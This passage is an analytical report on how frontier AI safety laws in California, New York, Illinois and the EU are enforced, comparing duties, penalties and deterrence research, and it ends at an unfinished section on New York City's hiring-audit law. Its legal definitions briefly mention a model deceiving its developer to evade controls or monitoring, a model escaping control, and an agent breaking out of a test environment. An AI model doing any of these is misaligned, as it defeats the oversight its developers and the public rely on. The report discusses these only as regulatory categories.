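# Enforcement of AI Safety and Audit Requirements: Who Will Police Them and Why

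## The safety and audit rules, and who can enforce them

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. A typical law requires a developer to write down how it guards against catastrophe, follow what it wrote, and tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Three American states and the European Union have such rules. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is much broader, but one chapter covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on the makers of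 the most powerful ones.

Enforcement means official or court action that compels a company to meet a duty or penalizes it for a breach. A law can also do some good through voluntary compliance, but that lasts only as long as the company wants to comply. These rules have little enforcement history. The first power to penalize a breach of any of them began in California in January 2026, and most of the New York and Illinois provisions have yet to take effect. Any forecast of who will police the rules therefore has to start from what the statutes require, whom they cover, and which officials can act on a breach.

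The three state laws share most of their wording. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signed its milder successor, SB 53, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act started out further from California's law, and an amendment brought it closer. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois then copied the pattern and added to it. Davis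 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on one "core regulatory template". A Sacramento judge's interpretation of "materially false or misleading" would not bind judges in New York or Illinois, but it could matter there because the same words apply to the same companies.

### Whom the laws cover, and the terms they use

In all three states, a *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to large developers. As training methods change, a fixed number of operations can stop identifying the most advanced models,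 so California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes.

The EU's nearest equivalent is the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so American companies that sell in Europe answer to EU regulators as well as state ones.

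The state laws cover only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out essentially unsupervised, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Systemic risk in the EU is broader and includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

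A *safety framework* (the statutory term is "frontier AI framework") is the document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), and the dangers of models it uses only internally. The developer decides what to write on each topic, and no official has to approve the result.

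A *critical safety incident* is any of four events:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

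The first three items in the definition require actual harm. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and into another company's servers, but injures nobody and causes modest damage, the incident falls outside the definition unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. State law therefore does not require reports of many events that the public would call safety incidents.

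A *compliance audit* is an outside check that a company followed the procedures required of it. It does not test whether a model is safe. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require one every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting. The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section that the audit does not cover, although the auditor will see any incident-handling procedures in the framework.

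The table compares the four laws. The state columns follow the statutory texts in AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main EU provisions are the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* and the fines in the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026).

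| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations); most duties only for large ones (over $500 million revenue) | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of such models on the EU market, wherever based; risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
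| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send summaries of internal-use risk; make no misleading safety statements | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years | As in New York, but disclosure statement every year; annual independent compliance audit | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents without undue delay; keep model and infrastructure secure |
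| Dates of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market); enforcement powers August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
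| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU maximum rises with turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The state maximums are fixed sums per violation. None of the three statutes has a rule for counting violations, so it is uncertain how much a developer could owe for ignoring its framework for six months.

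### Five kinds of duty

The duties in the table fall into five kinds: a developer may have to publish documents, report to government, follow its own framework, make no misleading statements, or keep risk at an acceptable level. Each kind requires different evidence. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a company's website, but proving that a company left too much risk in a model requires judging how risky the model is and how much risk is acceptable.

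All three state laws require developers to publish transparency reports as well as the framework. Every frontier developer, large or not, must post a report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten framework topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This difference may matter because New York's wording gives officials more ground to reject a vague document. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full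 version for five years.

Developers must **report to government** when a critical safety incident occurs. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that always reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours when there is such a risk, will meet the deadline in every state. Every three months, or on another schedule they set or agree on, large developers must also send a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Each state exempts the incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, so much of this information stays out of public view.

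The duty to **follow one's own framework** is the most unusual of the five. Each state law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and treats failure to comply with it as a violation in itself. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal standard, but the developer sets that standard and can change it. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. A developer that finds a safeguard too burdensome can therefore lawfully drop it by following this process, but it cannot lawfully skip a safeguard that is still in the published text.

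A separate ban prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or **misleading statements** about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. As worded, the ban covers more than the required documents and would apply to a blog post or an interview with a chief executive.

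None of the three state laws contains a general duty to **keep risk acceptable**. The California and New York legislatures wrote in their opening statements of purpose that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but they did not make due care a duty. A developer whose framework openly tolerates a great deal of danger would comply with all three laws if it followed that framework exactly.

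The Illinois audit adds a check on the other duties. Auditors can use records to determine whether a company published what was required and did what its framework describes. They do not have to judge whether the framework is good. Lawmakers who want auditors to judge that would have to require a different kind of audit, based on a standard of acceptable risk.

The AI Act is almost the opposite, since its main requirements are of the fifth kind. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate the risks they find. They must also maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, a company must tell the Commission if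 it knows that a model it is developing will be classed as having systemic risk. The Act requires less of providers in what they publish. All general-purpose providers must post a summary of the content they trained on, but Article 55 does not require them to publish a safety framework. The Act has no general ban on misleading the public about safety, though Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

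Companies can't be sure what words like "adequate" require, and the EU's main attempt to help is the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Its Safety and Security chapter turns the risk-management duties into specific measures, including a commitment to adopt and implement a safety framework. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission can still act against a company that signs, but signing gives the company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the duties by other adequate means. The third kind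 of duty, to follow one's own framework, therefore enters EU law indirectly, through a voluntary code.

The Act's meaning is not yet settled. The European Commission has issued guidelines explaining how it interprets the rules on general-purpose models, and it will base enforcement on them. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines do not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

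### Who may take action

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. The attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. SB 53 allows recovery of its civil penalties "only by the Attorney General". The Illinois statute is just as explicit, and New York's gives the attorney general the power to bring the action. New York and Illinois also rule out a private right of action, which is the right of a person or group outside government to sue over a breach. A rival company or campaign group that catches a developer breaking its framework can complain or publicize the breach, but it cannot sue for the penalty. All three statutes preserve people's rights under other laws, so a victim can still bring an ordinary claim for injury.

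California lets one group of private individuals, "covered employees", sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act. These are employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The employee cannot collect the penalty for the underlying violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Illinois has similar protections and also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosure of a violation. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

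In each state, the civil penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general cannot seek these civil penalties if it fails to do so.

Most of the agencies that receive information are not the ones that sue. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them but need not pass them to the attorney general. In New York, they go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which "shall consider" forwarding them. Illinois requires developers to report to its emergency management agency and the attorney general at the same time. In New York and Illinois, large developers pay proportionate shares of the cost of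 administering the law, and the agency itself can levy the $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement after notice and a hearing. New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. In Illinois, any civil penalties go into a fund belonging to the attorney general's office.

The EU concentrates these functions in one institution. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Outsiders can report suspected breaches to it, but they cannot impose or claim a fine. A US state attorney general has to persuade a judge before a developer owes anything, whereas the Commission can fine a provider by its own decision after sending preliminary findings and hearing the company's reply. The provider must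 then go to the Court of Justice to challenge the fine, and the court may cancel, reduce or increase it. However, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, while the state penalty clauses contain no such general requirement.

### A duty in force and a duty enforced

A duty is in force once the law obliges a company to act. An authority can enforce that duty only once it has the power to compel or punish, and it may choose not to use that power. In California, the duties and the attorney general's power to enforce them took effect on the same day. Illinois delayed its framework and audit duties until 2028. In the EU, the duties took effect a year before the enforcement powers.

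From August 2, 2025, providers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market had to comply with the Act, but the AI Office could not yet force them to. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises companies on the Act, the office spent the year helping providers with implementation, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission says most of the relevant providers signed the Code of Practice. This is some evidence that companies will accept safety duties before they can be fined, at least when they expect fines to become possible on a known date. It is weaker evidence that they carried out those duties, because during that year the AI Office could not use the Act's formal powers to check by demanding documents or access to a model.

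Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They let the Commission demand information, access models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risk, restrict a model's sale, and impose fines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted that July, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems but did not change this date. Daily practice may have changed less than the law. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reported that the AI Office expects to continue and intensify its dialogues with companies, and to use formal powers when those dialogues prove insufficient. Article 101 does not specify whether the Commission may fine a company for conduct during the first year, so a careful provider will have kept its evaluations and incident records from August 2025 onward.

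For older models, the AI Office gets its enforcement powers before the duties apply. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

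## When a penalty changes what a company does

Whether the power to fine a company makes breaking a rule unprofitable depends on what compliance costs, how likely a penalty is and how large it would be. Economists have a standard way to combine these quantities, and it gives very different results for the American and European laws.

### The economics of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. Earlier theories looked for something unusual about offenders, such as their upbringing or even the shape of their skulls. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money in other ways. Applied to a company that cares only about money, the theory predicts compliance when

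**C < pF + L**

Here C is the cost of complying, minus any benefit the company gets from the safeguard itself. p is the chance that an authority catches and penalizes the company, and F is the fine. L is the other losses the company should expect from a breach, such as court orders, lost customers, bad publicity and damages paid to victims. Becker converted all punishment into a single sum of money, but separating L is useful here because the state laws cap the fine and not the other losses.

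The expected fine is pF, the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the fine. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), a 1970 essay that builds on Becker's, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain loss of $100. For a risk-neutral company, only the expected fine matters, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing $10 million. Becker showed that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its size, while the reverse is true of those who dislike risk.

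Catching offenders takes investigators and court time, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. A government facing risk-neutral offenders could therefore save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormous sums. Stigler's main objection to this policy was that penalties also have to discourage people from moving on to worse offenses. If a thief loses his hand for stealing any amount, he has no reason to stop at five dollars. California's law has a version of this problem, since its maximum fine is $1 million both for filing an incident report late and for abandoning the most expensive safeguard in a framework.

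Stigler also proposed setting the fine by adding the harm from the offense to the cost of enforcement, then dividing the total by the chance of detection. If skipping a safeguard creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an incident causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million. If the authority penalizes one such breach in ten, the fine should be at least $10 million, ten times California's maximum for one violation.

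The chance of a penalty is partly a political choice. Stigler pointed out that legislators can keep a strict law but give the agency too little money to enforce it, and that adjusting a budget is easier for them than amending a statute. He also criticized agencies for justifying their budgets with counts of activity. The Federal Trade Commission could report that it had inspected 12,625 fur and textile plants and settled 213 cases in a year, but those figures did not measure how much harm it had prevented. An agency that wants a long list of cases will choose easy ones, so a company should expect a penalty to be more likely for a missing web page than for a poorly run safety test.

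### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer has annual turnover of $60 billion and has committed in its framework to run a set of tests before each major release. Skipping them once would save $10 million. Assume for now that L is zero.

Under California's law, the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million. A company that gained $10 million from a violation would come out $9 million ahead even if the attorney general were certain to discover it and win the full amount. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

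If skipping the tests also breached the AI Act's duty to evaluate the model, the EU could fine the same company up to 3% of turnover, or $1.8 billion. Complying for $10 million is then cheaper if the chance of a maximum fine exceeds about 0.6% ($10 million divided by $1.8 billion). If the company expects the Commission to impose only a hundredth of the maximum, the chance of a fine has to exceed 56%.

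The table applies the same division to other sanctions. It assumes that a company ignored its framework for 180 days and that a court might count each day as a violation, which the state laws neither require nor rule out. The last row assumes the Commission orders a model off the EU market for 90 days and the model earns $2 billion a year there.

| Sanction | Amount at stake | Chance of the sanction above which compliance is cheaper |
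|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| California, 180 violations | $180 million | 5.6% |
| New York or Illinois, 180 violations | $538 million | 1.9% |
| EU fine, maximum | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| EU fine, one hundredth of maximum | $18 million | 56% |
| EU order withdrawing the model for 90 days | About $490 million in sales | 2.0% |

The rule for counting violations changes the result more than the difference between California's and New York's maximums does. Legislators could keep a modest fine per violation and still deter expensive breaches by writing the law so that each day, or each model, counts separately. The withdrawal figure is rougher than the others because the company would lose its profit on those sales rather than the full revenue, but some customers might switch to a rival permanently.

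Repeated offenses also increase the risk of being caught, though less than one might expect. If the chance of conviction for each offense is p, Stigler's formula gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offenses as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A company with a 5% chance of being caught at each release would have a 46% chance of being caught at least once in twelve releases, by which time it would have saved $120 million. If the authority penalized only the one release it discovered, the company would keep most of that saving.

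A fine of $1 million can still enforce cheap duties. If a transparency report costs $100,000 to prepare and a company that publishes nothing has a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected fine is $500,000, five times the cost of the report. Even the $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement in New York and Illinois adds up to $365,000 a year, which is probably more than it costs to fill in the statement.

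The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the Illinois audit requirement. If an audit costs less than $1 million and the attorney general is almost certain to notice if it is missing, large developers have a financial reason to commission one. The auditor may then find that the company skipped $10 million worth of tests, which could raise the chance of a penalty from 5% to nearly 100%. For a single $1 million violation, the expected fine would rise from $50,000 to about $1 million, still only a tenth of what the company saved. Better detection will not deter companies from skipping the tests unless a court counts many violations or the finding causes the company some other loss.

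### Whether the chance or the size of a penalty matters more

Pollution control offers the best data on how companies respond to penalties, because American factories must measure and report what they discharge into rivers. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used monthly records from 1990 to 1996 to track violations at 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 federal and state authorities. It estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and formal actions without a fine, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance, had no detectable effect.

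Whether there had been a recent fine seems to have mattered more than its size. A 10% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by only about 1%. The two-thirds figure also starts from a low base, since only about 2% of plants were in violation in an average month. The mills reported their own discharges every month, and employees who falsified the reports could be jailed. No AI developer files a monthly figure that shows whether it followed its framework, so a fine may have less effect on a company that thinks its breach would stay hidden.

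*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) compared how the likelihood and size of penalties affected wastewater pollution from large American chemical plants. When penalties were both likely and large, an increase in either reduced pollution, and likelihood had the stronger effect. But an increase in either was followed by more pollution when penalties were rare and small. One possible reason is that weak threats annoy managers who would otherwise have cooperated, without deterring anyone.

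That result calls for caution, though it would be worrying for a law with a $1 million cap. In a 2014 draft of the study, Earnhart and Friesen tried three ways of measuring the threat of enforcement, and only one produced statistically significant effects. The outcome they measured was the ratio of actual to permitted discharges, which averaged 0.32, so a plant could raise its ratio considerably and remain well within the law. The study therefore offers some evidence that weak penalties reduce voluntary effort, but less that they cause companies to break rules.

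Studies using different methods disagree about whether the size or the likelihood of a penalty matters more. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Friesen and Earnhart (2012) gave regulated facilities hypothetical choices and found that they responded equally to the size and likelihood of fines. According to the literature review in Earnhart and Friesen's draft, studies of ordinary crime tend to find that likelihood matters more, while some laboratory experiments find the opposite.

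Inspections are a poor substitute for penalties. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive extra inspections, according to the project page of the same name from J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials. The treatment more than doubled inspections, but compliance rose only slightly.

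The researchers attributed the result to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This suggests that annual audits of every large AI developer will achieve less than one would expect from their number unless the authority can also follow up where it suspects a serious breach.

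Research on workplace safety supports the same conclusion, but with less certainty. *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (Institute for Work & Health, 2015) describes a review that found strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. The published version, *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016), included 43 studies from 11,947 search results. However, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues reviewed the same field for the medical research organization Cochrane in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013). They judged the effect of fines uncertain and rated the quality of the evidence low to very low. Given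 this evidence, I would not expect a precise ranking of the likelihood and size of penalties to carry over to AI companies.

### How one penalty affects other companies

Almost all of the drop in violations that Shimshack and Ward measured came from mills that had not paid the fine. The effect on other mills in the state reduced violations by about 64%, and including the fined mill's response raised that only to 67%. Managers apparently learned from a neighbor's fine that the regulator was willing to impose one, and revised their estimate of p. The effect on other mills fell to about 27% in the second year.

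Frontier developers are few, share the same regulators and employ lawyers who follow each other's cases. A first penalty against one developer could change how likely the others think they are to be penalized, so an early case is worth far more to an authority than the fine it collects. An early defeat in court could also weaken deterrence for all of them. The paper-mill figures suggest that an authority would have to bring another case within a year or two to keep its reputation for enforcement.

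Publicity can have the same kind of effect. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose safety penalties exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment, because workplaces with penalties just above and just below it should be much alike apart from the publicity. He found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces nearby as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

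The local effect was large, with 73% fewer violations at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometers, according to a 2017 draft by Johnson. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces a year, so the companies that improved had little reason to expect a visit. Facilities improved where labor unions were strong but not where they were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The likely reason is that workers used the news to demand safer conditions.

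Publicity affects the formula mainly through L. A $1 million penalty against an AI developer could therefore matter if business customers, investors or scarce technical staff treated it as a reason to go elsewhere, but much less if they saw it as a paperwork dispute. State officials can influence this reaction by publishing what the company did, in terms customers can understand, along with the amount of the fine. Legislators could go further and require that audit findings about serious breaches be published, with redactions for security.

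### Companies that comply anyway

The formula assumes a company cares only about money, but many companies behave better than it predicts. The chemical plants in Earnhart and Friesen's sample discharged, on average, 68% less than their permits allowed. Most paper mills met their limits in most months, even though regulators punished few of the violations they detected.

Some of the extra effort is still a response to enforcement. Discharges vary with weather and human error, and a plant that aims well below its limit is less likely to exceed it by accident. Pressure from customers, investors and local communities also belongs in L. But Earnhart and Friesen's model includes another motive, the satisfaction managers get from obeying the law, and in the model threats can weaken that satisfaction. An authority that always starts with threats may then need them to get any compliance at all.

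The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way around this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arranged sanctions in a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator uses persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. A well-meaning company never faces the harsher sanctions, but the threat of them gives a calculating company a reason to cooperate. The regulator can be friendly at the base because the sanctions at the top are severe and the company believes the regulator would use them.

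The EU's rules resemble this pyramid. The AI Office can begin with dialogue and move up to a fine or a restriction on a model's sale. The state laws give attorneys general a narrower range of options, from an informal letter or negotiation to a lawsuit over a capped civil penalty. An attorney general can persuade a developer that already wants to comply, but has less leverage over one that doesn't.

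In the paper-mill study, orders and notices without fines had no detectable effect. Eighteen of the 23 authorities had issued such formal actions, but only eight had fined any mill for the violations in question. A notice carries little threat when the authority never fines anyone, so the result fits Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about a pyramid with no top and is not necessarily evidence against the lower levels.

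Professional norms already affect AI companies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who build AI systems. They found that awareness of responsible practice had grown and that the work had become more routine and professional. They recommend that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build their capacity for this work before a law takes effect. The early signatures on the EU's Code of Practice are consistent with that advice.

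This evidence can't show whether a company signed a code because its staff believe in it or because it may face fines within a year and wants a good record. Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners say they do than of what a law caused. New legislation alone has had mixed results in other fields. The Institute for Work & Health's review found moderate evidence that new workplace safety laws did not reduce injuries, but strong evidence that smoking bans reduced exposure to smoke. Its lead author suggested that the bans worked partly because anyone could tell whether a workplace was complying.

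Norms are also likely to be weakest where compliance is most expensive. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often lacked the training and organizational support to do responsible AI work well, which implies that willing employees do not always get the time and money they need. A safeguard that delays a major release by a month could cost a developer far more than the $10 million in the worked example. Safety staff who want that delay have to convince executives who are watching a rival's release date. A possible fine of 3% of turnover strengthens their case considerably more than one of $1 million, which barely helps.

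## How breaches are found: inspection, complaints and New York City's hiring audits

A penalty deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the breach. An authority can send its own staff to look for breaches or wait for other people to report them. New York City has relied mainly on complaints to enforce its AI audit law. The law covers employers that use hiring software, not the developers of frontier models, but it has required annual independent audits since July 2023, more than four years before the Illinois audit duty begins.

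### Patrols and alarms

The usual names for the two methods come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which describes how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency decisions on its own initiative, aiming to find and discourage violations of its wishes. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge agency decisions, and it steps in when they object. The same distinction applies to an agency that supervises companies. Here, *patrol oversight* means that the authority inspects companies whether or not anyone has complained, and *alarm oversight* means that it waits for outsiders to report a problem.

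Scholars at the time accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had noticed only the lack of patrols, and that members of Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that politicians want credit from potential supporters. A politician on patrol spends much time examining decisions that no supporter objects to, and earns little credit for it. A patrol also covers only a sample of decisions, so it misses some that do make supporters angry. An alarm alerts the politician to exactly those decisions, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding them.

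McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms could work better than patrols when a law's goals are vague, because complaints about particular cases help legislators decide what they meant. They expected alarms to predominate but some patrols to continue.

Their argument about what politicians prefer is persuasive. But alarms can miss the most serious breaches if the people affected don't notice them or don't recognize them as breaches. A rancher who loses a grazing permit knows about the decision and who made it, but a job applicant whom a computer program ranks 400th out of 500 may never learn that the program exists.

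### Mistakes that nobody reports

People who benefit from an agency's mistake have good reason not to report it. The economist Canice Prendergast studied this problem in public agencies, and Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* summarizes his work. A suspect will not complain that a police officer should have arrested him, and an unqualified immigrant will not hand back a green card. People who are wrongly arrested or refused do complain. An agency that judges its staff by complaints therefore hears about errors that harm the people it deals with, but almost never about errors in their favor.

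Staff can learn to avoid work that brings complaints. From 1998, the Los Angeles Police Department made complaining easier and investigated every complaint, up from between 50% and 70% earlier in the decade. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. In narcotics cases, there is usually no victim to object if an officer does nothing. Prendergast described the officers' behavior as "drive and wave". These are before-and-after figures from one city during a police scandal, so we can't tell how much of the fall the complaints system caused.

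The same asymmetry affects agencies that regulate companies. If an agency wrongly accuses a company, the company's lawyers will object at once, but if the agency overlooks a breach, it may hear nothing, because the company gains from the mistake and the people at risk don't know about the breach. Prendergast recommends that agencies pay more attention when complaints are unusually scarce, but New York City paid less.

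### What New York City's law requires

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The City Council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, postponed the start twice while it wrote the detailed rules.

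An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and what qualifications the tool assesses.

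The audit's central measure is the *impact ratio*, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can audit a tool, publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it might breach others.

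The city can impose a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, according to American Legal Publishing's *§ 20-872 Penalties*, and it counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. The state frontier laws have no such counting rule. At $1,500 a day, an employer that ignored the audit duty for a year would owe up to $547,500, the theoretical maximum given in *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law done with students at Cornell University. The study also notes that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

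The employer initially decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the department's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human decision. All three tests depend on how the employer makes its decisions, so two employers could buy the same program and only one would need an audit, because the other tells its recruiters to give interviews more weight. Nobody outside the company can easily check whether the recruiters do so.

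### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

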